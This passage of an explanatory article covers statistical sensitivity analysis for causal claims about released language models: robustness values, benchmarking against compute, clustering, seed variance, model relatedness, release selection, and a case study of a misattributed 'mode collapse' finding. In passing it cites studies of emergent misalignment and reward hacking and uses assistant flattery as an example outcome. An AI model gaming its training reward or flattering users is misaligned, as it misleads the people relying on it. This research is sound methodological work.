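The middle row of that table is what Cinelli and Hazlett call the robustness value, the partial R² that a hidden factor needs with both treatment and outcome to bring the estimate to zero. To derive it, set both shares equal to RV and the bias equal to the estimate, which is |t| standard errors:

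|t| = √df · RV / √(1 − RV)

Writing f for |t|/√df and squaring gives RV² + f²·RV − f² = 0. The positive root is

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

With a t-value of 3 and 50 degrees of freedom, f² is 9/50, or 0.18, and RV is ½(√0.7524 − 0.18), or 0.34. A hidden factor that explains 34 percent of the leftover variation in both RLHF use and flattery would remove the effect, and one that explains less of each would not.

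A weaker factor is enough to make the result lose significance. The formula gives the strength required if t*/√(df − 1) is first subtracted from f, where t* is the t-value needed for significance with df − 1 degrees of freedom. Here t* is 2.01, so f falls from 0.424 to 0.137 and the robustness value falls to 13 percent.

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the hidden factor explains all the leftover variation in the outcome. To remove the effect in that case, the factor must explain f²/(1 + f²) of the leftover variation in the treatment, which is 15 percent in the invented table. This share equals the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome.

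Because f divides the t-value by √df, equally significant results can differ greatly in how well they withstand confounding. All three regressions below have a t-value of 3:

| Degrees of freedom | Removes the effect | Removes its 5% significance | Needed with the treatment in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 47% |
| 50 | 34% | 13% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

A tiny study does not protect against confounding, though the top row might suggest it. With 10 degrees of freedom, only a very large estimate can reach a t-value of 3, and estimates from so few models are often large by chance. The version that accounts for statistical significance is safer to use, and it falls much further in the top row than in the middle one.

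The bottom row might come from a researcher who entered thousands of test conversations as separate data points. Its percentages are not comparable with those in the other rows, because most of the variation between single conversations is noise that no training choice could explain. A hidden difference between models could account for only a small part of that variation, so 4 percent may be a large share for it to explain.

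As with the E-value, no fixed cut-off makes a result safe. Cinelli and Hazlett say that a robustness value of 15 percent would hardly be reassuring in a poorly controlled regression, where nobody understands what else influenced the treatment, but could be if the researcher knew how the treatment was assigned. Comparisons of released models are usually closer to the poorly controlled case, since outsiders rarely know why a company chose one training method over another.

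The partial R² describes a hidden factor's strength over the whole table, whereas gamma must be large enough for the most extreme pair. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, use simulated data to show how much this difference can matter for a measure closely related to gamma. In their example, the worst-case limit on the odds reaches 19, although the hidden factor affects most people's chances of treatment far less. They propose limiting the average strength of confounding instead, which gives narrower bounds.

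### As strong as compute

Few people have an intuition for whether a hidden factor could explain 34 percent of the leftover variation in RLHF use. It may be easier to judge whether it could be as strong as a factor in the table, such as log compute, or twice as strong. Researchers call this comparison benchmarking.

Suppose that log compute explains 10 percent of the variation in RLHF use that remains after accounting for date, and 10 percent of the variation in flattery that remains after accounting for date and RLHF. Call these shares r_D and r_Y. Cinelli and Hazlett define a hidden factor as *k* times as strong as compute if it would explain *k* times these shares when compute itself is left out of the regression. They show that its strength with compute back in the regression is

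R²(treatment) = k · r_D/(1 − r_D)

R²(outcome) ≤ η² · r_Y/(1 − r_Y)

where η = (√k + c)/√(1 − c²), and c² is the product of k·r_D/(1 − k·r_D) and r_D/(1 − r_D). Putting these into the bias formula gives the worst case for each strength:

| Strength of the hidden factor | R²(treatment) | R²(outcome) | Remaining effect of RLHF | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as log compute | 11% | 14% | 4.1 points | 2.1 |
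| Twice as strong | 22% | 29% | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| Three times as strong | 33% | 44% | −0.7 points | −0.4 |

The estimate would remain barely significant if the table omitted another factor as strong as compute, but its sign could reverse if the omitted factor were three times as strong as compute.

A common shortcut is to skip the correction and treat *k* times the observed shares as the hidden factor's strength. For a factor three times as strong as compute, this gives 30 percent for both shares and leaves an effect of +0.9 points, so the effect appears to survive a factor that could reverse it.

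Part of the error arises because holding the treatment fixed can make two of its otherwise unrelated causes correlate. Suppose developers are more likely to use RLHF if a model is large or if they like a warm tone. Among assistants with RLHF, the small ones will then tend to come from developers who like a warm tone, since size gave those developers little reason to use it. The regression therefore attributes part of the effect of tone to size and misestimates how strongly size is related to flattery.

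Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate this with simulated data in which the treatment has no effect and a hidden factor is exactly like a measured one. Leaving out the hidden factor produces an estimated effect of 0.5. Under the shortcut, a factor like the measured one would appear to reduce this estimate only to 0.31, but the correct bound is zero.

Choosing the benchmark is harder than the arithmetic. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, to study whether being injured in attacks on their villages made people more or less willing to make peace. The injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1, and the robustness value is 13.9 percent. The researchers use gender as the benchmark because the attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise had little way to choose victims within a village. A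 hidden factor three times as strong as gender would still leave a positive estimate of 0.03.

The result is very different when the benchmark is the respondents' home villages. In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett report that a factor only a fifth as strong as village would turn the estimate negative, to −0.068. They consider such a factor unlikely because the regression already compares people from the same village and attackers had little reason to target individuals.

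Among released models, the developer is the closest equivalent to the village. It probably accounts for much of the variation in both training methods and behaviour, so a hidden factor even a fraction as strong could matter. Comparing models from the same developer would remove this difference, but only if that developer released models both with and without the treatment. A researcher who benchmarks against a weak variable can make almost any estimate look robust, and Cinelli and Hazlett ask readers to demand a reason for the choice of benchmark.

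The benchmark formulas also assume that the hidden factor is unrelated to the measured ones, or else they describe only the part of it that the measured factors don't explain. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) develops a method for cases where the hidden and measured factors are correlated. They probably are correlated in released models, since developers with more compute can also afford better data and more annotators. Calling data quality "as strong as compute" would then have to refer only to the part of data quality that compute doesn't predict, and the strength of that part is hard to judge.

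### Models from the same family

The 54 assistants might belong to only 12 model families. Assistants in one family share data, staff and often the decision to use RLHF, so their errors are correlated, and the ordinary standard error of 2 points is probably too small. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard error by family, which allows for this correlation. If the clustered standard error is 4 points, the t-value falls to 1.5.

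The robustness value is still 34 percent, because clustering changes the uncertainty of the 6-point estimate but not the estimate itself. A hidden factor must be as strong as before to bring it to zero. The bias formula contains the classical standard error, which assumes independent errors of equal size, only because multiplying it by √df gives the ratio of the two leftover spreads. Multiplying the clustered standard error by √df does not give that ratio, so putting the clustered t-value into the formula for the robustness value would produce the wrong answer, 19 percent.

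The mistake can also make a result look more robust than it is. Clustered standard errors are sometimes smaller than classical ones, especially with few clusters. If the clustered standard error were 1.5 points, the t-value would be 4 and the formula would give 43 percent.

Clustering does affect significance. With a clustered t-value of 1.5, the invented estimate is not significant even without a hidden factor, so the 13 percent calculated earlier overstates its robustness. Cinelli and colleagues recommend handling clustering and the hidden factor separately. The researcher first assumes a strength for the hidden factor, then draws whole families at random, with replacement, to make a new table. The researcher reruns the regression on this table and subtracts the bias from the hidden factor to get one adjusted estimate, then repeats the process a thousand times to see how much the estimate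 varies. There is no simple formula for the robustness value in this case, so the researcher has to try different strengths until the interval reaches zero.

In the Darfur survey, resampling whole villages barely changed the confidence interval. For a hidden factor as strong as gender, the 95 percent interval is 0.035 to 0.118 with resampling and 0.032 to 0.118 by the classical method. Resampling whole families of released models should usually change the interval more, because all the models in a family often have the same treatment, while people in the same village could differ in whether they were injured. With only a dozen families, the resampling is also unreliable.

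Published tables often give only clustered standard errors. A reader can still calculate the robustness value if the paper reports R² with and without the treatment. R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the regression explains, and f² is the gain in R² from adding the treatment, divided by the share still unexplained after adding it. In the invented table, adding RLHF raises R² from 0.528 to 0.60, so f² is 0.072/0.40 = 0.18, as before.

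### What a stable estimate shows

Economists often judge hidden confounding by adding the controls they have and checking whether the estimate changes. If it hardly moves, they conclude that factors they couldn't measure would probably not move it much either. Oster (2019) shows in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that this inference is unsafe unless they also check how much the controls add to R².

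Her example uses simulated data in which education has no effect on wages, and two kinds of ability explain all of the apparent effect. Without controls, the estimate is 0.202. Adding the kind of ability that varies a lot reduces it to 0.002 and raises R² from 0.004 to 0.990. Adding the other kind instead, which varies little, reduces the estimate only to 0.200. The estimate looks stable, but R² is only 0.013, so the control has explained almost none of the variation in wages.

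Oster's method scales the movement of the estimate by the movement of R². It needs two assumptions from the researcher. R²max is the R² that the regression would have if it included the hidden factors too. Delta (δ) compares selection on hidden factors with selection on measured ones. More exactly, combine the measured factors into one index, weighted by their effects on the outcome, and do the same for the hidden factors. For each index, divide its covariance with the treatment by its variance. Delta is the hidden index's result divided by the measured index's result. A rough version of the adjusted estimate is then

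adjusted estimate ≈ estimate with controls − δ × (fall in the estimate) × (R²max − R² with controls) / (rise in R²)

In the invented table, controlling for compute and date lowers the estimate from 10 points to 6. Suppose it also raises R² from 0.30 to 0.60. If R²max is 0.78, the adjusted estimate is about 6 − δ × 4 × 0.18/0.30, or 6 − 2.4δ. This reaches zero when δ is 2.5, so selection on hidden factors would have to be two and a half times as strong as selection on compute and date to eliminate the estimated effect.

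Oster recommends the rough version only for building intuition and checking published tables, because it requires the controls to have the same relative importance for the treatment as for the outcome. Her exact formula also uses the variances of the treatment and outcome, and the share of the treatment's variation that the controls explain. The numbers in the invented table imply that this share is a third, which makes the exact δ only 1.4. The rough version therefore makes the result look much safer here than it is.

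Many researchers treat a result as robust if δ must exceed 1 to overturn it, arguing that they will have measured the most important factors first. Oster tested this on wage survey data by hiding different combinations of family background variables and trying to recover the estimate with all of them included. The range between the ordinary estimate and the adjusted one contained the right answer in 89 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the ordinary confidence interval. In 28 of the 211 cases δ was above 1, and in nearly all of these the hidden variables included the education of at least one parent.

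In comparisons of released models, δ could also exceed 1, because training data, which developers often keep secret, may affect a model as much as parental education affects a wage.

Cinelli and Hazlett object that most users misread δ as a simple comparison of how well hidden and measured factors explain the treatment, when it also weights each factor by its effect on the outcome. They give a case in which δ is 1 although the hidden factor explains only a quarter as much of the treatment's variation as the measured one. Likewise, at the exact δ of 1.4 in the invented table, the hidden factor explains 19 percent of the variation in RLHF use, while compute and date explain 33 percent. A hidden factor that explains less of the variation in RLHF use than the measured ones would therefore be enough to cancel the effect.

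R²max is also hard to choose. Setting it to 1 assumes that no part of the outcome is random, and lowers the exact δ in the invented table to 0.75. Oster suggests 1.3 times the R² with controls, which gives the 0.78 used earlier. She chose the multiplier so that at least 90 percent of the results in a sample of randomised studies would survive the adjustment. About 45 percent of the non-randomised results she examined survived it.

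This rule gives an impossible R²max, above 1, when the controls already explain more than about 77 percent of the variation. In Oster's sample of economics papers the average R² with controls was 0.40, so the problem was less common. Regressions across language models often fit much better, particularly when the outcome is a benchmark score and compute is among the controls. When the rule gives a value above 1, the researcher has to set R²max to 1 or justify a lower figure, for example from how much the scores vary between repeated training runs.

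In *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation*, Loh and Vansteelandt (2021) remove measured controls one at a time, record how the estimate changes, and extend the trend to guess what further controls would do. This requires every confounder to have had some chance of being recorded, but trade secrets have almost no chance of appearing in a table of released models. Such a table also has far fewer entries and measured characteristics than their medical example, which covers 72 characteristics of 2,707 patients.

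### Estimates from machine learning

All of these calculations assume that the researcher fitted a linear regression. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) extends the bias formula to flexible machine-learning methods, which can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. The limit on the bias again depends on how much the hidden variables would add to the recorded ones in explaining the outcome and the treatment. It applies to both average treatment effects and effects on subgroups.

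The extension helps less than it might seem to when comparing released models, because flexible methods need many rows to learn the shape of a relationship and a few dozen related models provide very little information. A linear regression with two or three controls is often all the data can support. The original formula can also allow for curvature by treating the missing curved terms as further hidden factors.

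Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use the same kind of bound to put a worst-case limit on a single language model's error on text that differs from its training data. The omitted variables are facts about the text or its writers that the model's internal representation does not capture. The rows in their data are pieces of text rather than models, so the bound can't show whether a training choice caused one released model to behave differently from another.

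## How much released models differ for unrecorded reasons

The calculations so far show how strong a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a result. Interpreting them also requires knowing how strong the hidden differences between released models usually are. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide figures for estimating this for test scores. They collected the scores, release dates and training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then measured how much the scores still differed after adjusting for compute, date and developer.

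### What compute, date and developer leave unexplained

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and include a correction for guessing. The regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the corrected score, and the left side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, 0.69 for 67 percent and 1.39 for 80 percent. The regression divides the release dates into three periods of nine to twelve months. It estimates a separate effect for each of ten major developers and groups the other developers into three categories by the average compute of their models.

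Ten times as much compute raises a model's score by 0.79 log-odds. Mertens and colleagues use this to express every other effect as an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's models score 1.41 log-odds higher than those of small developers with the same compute and period, equivalent to using 60.5 times as much compute. The factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 61 for Nvidia. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

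Large differences in compute efficiency remain even among models from the same developer. Among the models of the ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile of the residuals uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, it is 186 times as efficient.

Mertens and colleagues do not turn the 41-fold gap into a typical difference between two models, but the conversion is short if the residuals are roughly normal:

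- A factor of 41 is 1.61 tenfold steps, and 1.61 × 0.79 is 1.27 log-odds.
- In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 0.50.
- The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 0.50 × √2, or 0.70.

About a third of pairs therefore differ by more than 0.70 log-odds, the gap between scores of 50 and 67 percent. The median gap is 0.47. The table compares this median with the median gap between models from different major developers, which also includes the spread of the ten developer effects (a standard deviation of 0.36).

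| Two models with equal compute and period | Median gap in log-odds | If the weaker scores 50%, the stronger scores | Compute that would produce the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 0.47 | 62% | 4 times as much |
| Different major developers | 0.59 | 64% | 5.5 times as much |

Comparing models from the same developer removes only about a third of the unexplained variance, because most of it is between models made by the same developer.

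This gives a rough yardstick for causal claims about test scores. If one treated model scores 60 percent and one untreated model scores 50 percent, the gap is 0.41 log-odds, which is smaller than the median gap between two models with the same recorded features. Comparing ten unrelated models on each side helps a lot, because it lowers the standard deviation of the difference between the averages to 0.22.

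Averaging cannot remove the bias from a hidden difference that is correlated with the treatment, but we can use the standard deviation of the residuals, 0.50 log-odds, to gauge how large that bias could be. Suppose some unrecorded feature of the data raises the log-odds by that amount. If half of all models had this feature, it would explain about a quarter of the residual variance, so an effect of that size is plausible. If 80 percent of treated models and 20 percent of untreated ones have it, the bias is 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30 log-odds. A treatment with no effect would then appear to raise scores from 50 to 57 percent.

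The yardstick has serious limits. It comes from one knowledge test, and models could differ more or less in flattery or dishonesty than in knowledge. The residuals also reflect errors in the data. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and for some proprietary models they had only an outsider's estimates. A wrong compute figure makes a model look unusually efficient or inefficient. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so current models may differ by more or less.

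There is less evidence on behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Their susceptibility varied substantially, with no clear relation to size. But the study trained each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset only once, so chance in training could explain some of the differences.

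### When only the random seed changes

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Seeds are unlikely to be confounders, because developers don't choose a training method based on the seed. But seeds add noise, which can look like an effect when two models are compared.

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, changing only the random seed between them. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the copies, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse on another. The original's exact training data was no longer available, so these gaps could have come from either chance or a difference in training.

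Sellam and colleagues distinguish a claim about one model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. A claim about RLHF or any other training method is about the procedure, so testing it requires several training runs. Their statistical method therefore resamples both the random seeds and the test questions.

The later *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

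These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smallest ones never did.

Seeds can matter a lot in post-training too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing datasets and training schedules, they retrained one version with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

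They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These numbers are uncertain because three runs are too few to estimate the true spread precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

Other training runs vary much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds for each version. The standard deviation was at most about half a point for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also ran three seeds and reports a margin of ±0.02 on the performance that training would eventually reach.

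The standard deviation in log-odds is 0.22 across the three Greek runs and about 0.02 for the larger code models, compared with 0.50 for released models from one developer. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but it suggests that seeds account for less than half of the unexplained differences between released models. The rest would come from the recipes or from errors in the data.

A single average can also hide how the runs vary. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained to add numbers did either well or badly on longer sums, with few in between. The Greek runs look similar, with two close together and one far below, but three runs are too few to confirm the pattern. If a recipe sometimes fails outright, a researcher with one run of each recipe may be comparing a successful run with a failed one.

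The seed affects some measures of behaviour more than others. In the Greek study, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent across the three models, but all three reasoned in Greek almost all the time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that, in the most extreme case, the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Harmfulness rose above the base model's level with every seed, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size.

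Changing only the random seed can even reverse the sign of a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. On its measure of faithful reasoning, the three runs with one of the rewards scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was individually statistically significant, so a researcher with only one of these models could have reported a confident finding in either direction, depending on which model it was.

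Such errors arise when a study counts test questions instead of training runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards), acknowledges that the error bars in its main results could be too narrow for this reason. Its appendix repeats the analysis with one number per run. The main comparisons remain significant at p = 0.008, the lowest possible value with four or five runs on each side.

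Noise in the test is a separate problem, and repeating the test can reduce it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics tests. On small tests, the standard deviation across repetitions was 5 to 15 points. One of these tests has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds more than 3 points.

### Why 56 models may count as 20

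Most of the 809 models in the study by Mertens and colleagues are fine-tuned versions of other models, and 770 of the leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models. Anything unusual about a base model's data can affect all the models derived from it, so the 809 models are not independent pieces of evidence.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the instructions used for its own released assistant and, separately, on those used for the other's. They repeated this with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

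The experiment supports treating models with the same base as related, but it doesn't show that the base always matters more. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as data, so they may differ more from each other than the two sets of instructions do. The grouping was also fairly loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03.

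Models from different companies can be alike too, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's outputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

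Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

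In the Helm data, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a researcher who relied on public records would have counted them as unrelated.

Different models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The study cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

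Researchers can look for undisclosed relationships between models by comparing their outputs, which requires no access to the weights and so also works for closed models. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour alone, and it consistently grouped models from the same family together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used answers to ordinary chat prompts to predict which of 38 models would fail together.

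The cost of relatedness can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For *n* models in families of *m*, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two models in the same family. With 56 models in families of four and an illustrative correlation of 0.6, the result is 56/2.8, or 20. Adding more models from the same families barely helps:

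| Sample, with a within-family correlation of 0.6 | Models | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 families of 4 | 56 | 20 |
| 14 families of 40 | 560 | 23 |
| 28 families of 4 | 112 | 40 |
| 56 unrelated models | 56 | 56 |

The right correlation to assume between related models depends on the outcome and on what the researcher has already adjusted for. The spread of developer effects in the study by Mertens and colleagues implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between models from the same developer. At that value, 56 models from 14 developers would provide about as much information as 27 independent models. Models built on the same base model should be more strongly correlated than this.

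The formula applies when all the models in a family have the same treatment, as when a company uses RLHF for everything it releases. If each of the 14 families instead had two treated and two untreated models, the resemblance would help. Comparing treated with untreated models in the same family cancels whatever the four have in common, so only the remaining 40 percent of the variance adds noise. The 56 models would then give as precise an estimate of the effect as 140 unrelated ones.

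Linguists have the same difficulty with languages, since related languages such as Spanish and Italian are not independent evidence about how grammar works. *Computational Typology* (2025) gives each language family its own component in the statistical model, which greatly improved the fit to the data. The same method works for AI models if there are enough families. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers limit their conclusions to the models they tested when they have very few independent groups of models.

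### Developers choose which models to release

Outsiders see only the models that developers choose to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

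To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so this gap was only due to chance in the votes. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

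The advantage grows with the number of variants. If their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two will be about 6 points above the company's average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Part of that lead is luck, which would disappear in a new test. The rest is a real difference between the variants, and a researcher who tests the published model later will still find it.

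A company's choice of which variant to release can look like an effect of its training method. Suppose people vote for assistants that agree with them. A company that tests 27 variants and picks the one with the most votes will tend to release an unusually flattering one, while a rival with only one variant will tend to release an average one. If the first company used RLHF and the second did not, RLHF will seem to increase flattery even if it has no effect on the average variant.

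Selection can also hide a real effect. In another invented case, a training method and better data each add 10 points to a baseline score of 50, and a company releases only models that reach 60. Half of its candidates use the method, and half of each group, with or without the method, have the better data.

| Candidate | Score | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | No |
| Better data only | 60 | Yes |
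| Method only | 60 | Yes |
| Both | 70 | Yes |

The published models with the method average 65 and those without it average 60, so the method appears to add only 5 points. But every published model without the method has the better data, because it would not have been released otherwise. The method and the data were unrelated among the candidates, so the data became a confounder only because of how models were selected for release.

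Selection also affects the yardstick from the 809 models. The best of ten variants varies only about 59 percent as much as a single variant would, so released models may differ less than the recipes behind them. A controlled run that a researcher reports regardless of its score is not selected this way, so it may fall outside the range that released models suggest.

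## Whether learning from human feedback makes a model's answers less varied

Chat assistants often give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question, and many researchers blame RLHF. An influential early version of this claim was based on a comparison of two released models, and it was wrong about how one of them had been trained.

In a November 2022 post, the pseudonymous researcher janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model from the GPT-3 series, with text-davinci-002, a later model that followed instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying, in almost the same words, that there was no single answer and that it was up to the individual, while davinci's replies varied widely. janus called this pattern "mode collapse", a term for a generator that keeps returning to a few outputs, and attributed it in the post's title to reinforcement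 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### A favourite random number

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. OpenAI's interface displayed these probabilities, so janus could read them directly instead of collecting thousands of answers. A fair draw of a whole number between 0 and 100 would give each number about 1 percent. When asked for a random number in that range, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The other model strongly preferred 97. Its favourite changed with the wording of the request, but was usually 97, 33 or 42, and received between 10 and 70 percent of the probability.

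Entropy expresses this narrowing as one number. If the possible answers have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A fair draw from 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number comes up 70 percent of the time and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.9 bits, about the same as a fair draw from seven numbers.

Raising the temperature setting counteracts a model's confidence by evening out the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1.4, janus found that text-davinci-002's answers about bugs barely changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but until then they followed the same template. This suggests that the model was not just more confident in general.

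### The wrong label

Soon after publishing the post, janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation described supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on answers from earlier models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for quality.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had published a paper on training its InstructGPT models with RLHF and listed text-davinci-002 as one of those models in its documentation. OpenAI mentioned only in a side note in a blog post that the versions available to customers were trained with a slightly different method. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

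The correction doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, because the model still learned to imitate answers that people had rated highly. RLHF could also have had an indirect effect. An OpenAI researcher said the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with few or none from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies, and outsiders had no way to check.

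The comparison also used the wrong base model, since text-davinci-002 was probably built on a newer one, code-davinci-002. This error mattered less, because the two base models usually chose random numbers in much the same way, according to janus's findings.

### A test with a model that did have RLHF

After janus's post appeared, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. In early 2023, a follow-up post from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, compared the new model with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97. Across four requests for a random number, two from the original post and two that imitated programming sessions, none of the three models consistently had the lowest entropy.

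The follow-up also repeated a storytelling test. In the original post, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the lawyer walking out. The older base model, davinci, wrote the same ending in six of ten attempts, but at a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.

The follow-up concluded that RLHF did not seem to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning. It also gave a theoretical reason, which is that RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. A small divergence limits how far entropy can fall, though according to the follow-up this limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

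Commenters objected that the entropy of the next word can miss the kind of sameness that people notice. If a model tells a 100-word joke and picks each word at random from two synonyms, the joke has 100 bits of entropy, but it's the same joke every time. janus's post described an OpenAI model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party. Commenters also complained that the newer models wrote almost nothing but cheerful rhyming poems. The follow-up's author agreed that this sameness was hard to measure, and had already tried comparing the meanings of whole answers, but the software scored similar answers as far apart.

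A later controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety in the next word separately from variety in whole outputs. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently, so the follow-up's measurements can't show whether RLHF makes whole answers more alike.

### Where sensitivity analysis stops

A reader of the original post asked text-davinci-002 to roll a six-sided die, and it gave six a probability of more than 73 percent. If davinci would have rolled fairly, giving six a probability of 17 percent, the risk ratio is 4.4 and the E-value is 8.2. The E-value is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away the difference. If the outcome is instead any roll other than six, the E-value is 5.6. Both E-values are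 large by the standards of medical research.

They offer almost no protection here. With one model on each side, every other difference between the models coincides with the supposed treatment, so a hidden factor could explain the result just by making a six 4.4 times as likely. Any unusual feature of the fine-tuning examples might do that.

The displayed probabilities are exact for these two models, but one model of each kind is also too few to estimate how much models trained in the same way vary. A regression with two rows, a constant and a treatment has no degrees of freedom left, so it has no standard error or robustness value. A single matched pair has a p-value of at least one half even without hidden bias, so there is no significant result whose sensitivity to hidden bias could be measured with Rosenbaum's gamma.

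The follow-up has the same problem because text-davinci-003 was also a single model, and a hidden difference between models can mask an effect as easily as create one.

More models would help with both problems, but they wouldn't fix a wrong label. The E-value measures how strong confounding would have to be to explain the gap, assuming the treatment labels are correct. It would still be 8.2 if the column labelled "RLHF" were relabelled "supervised fine-tuning".

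Errors in labelling how models were trained usually make an effect look smaller if they are unrelated to the models' behaviour. But janus later explained that RLHF had seemed the likely training method because of the model's behaviour, since reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy. Inferring the training method from behaviour can create an apparent association between the two where none exists.

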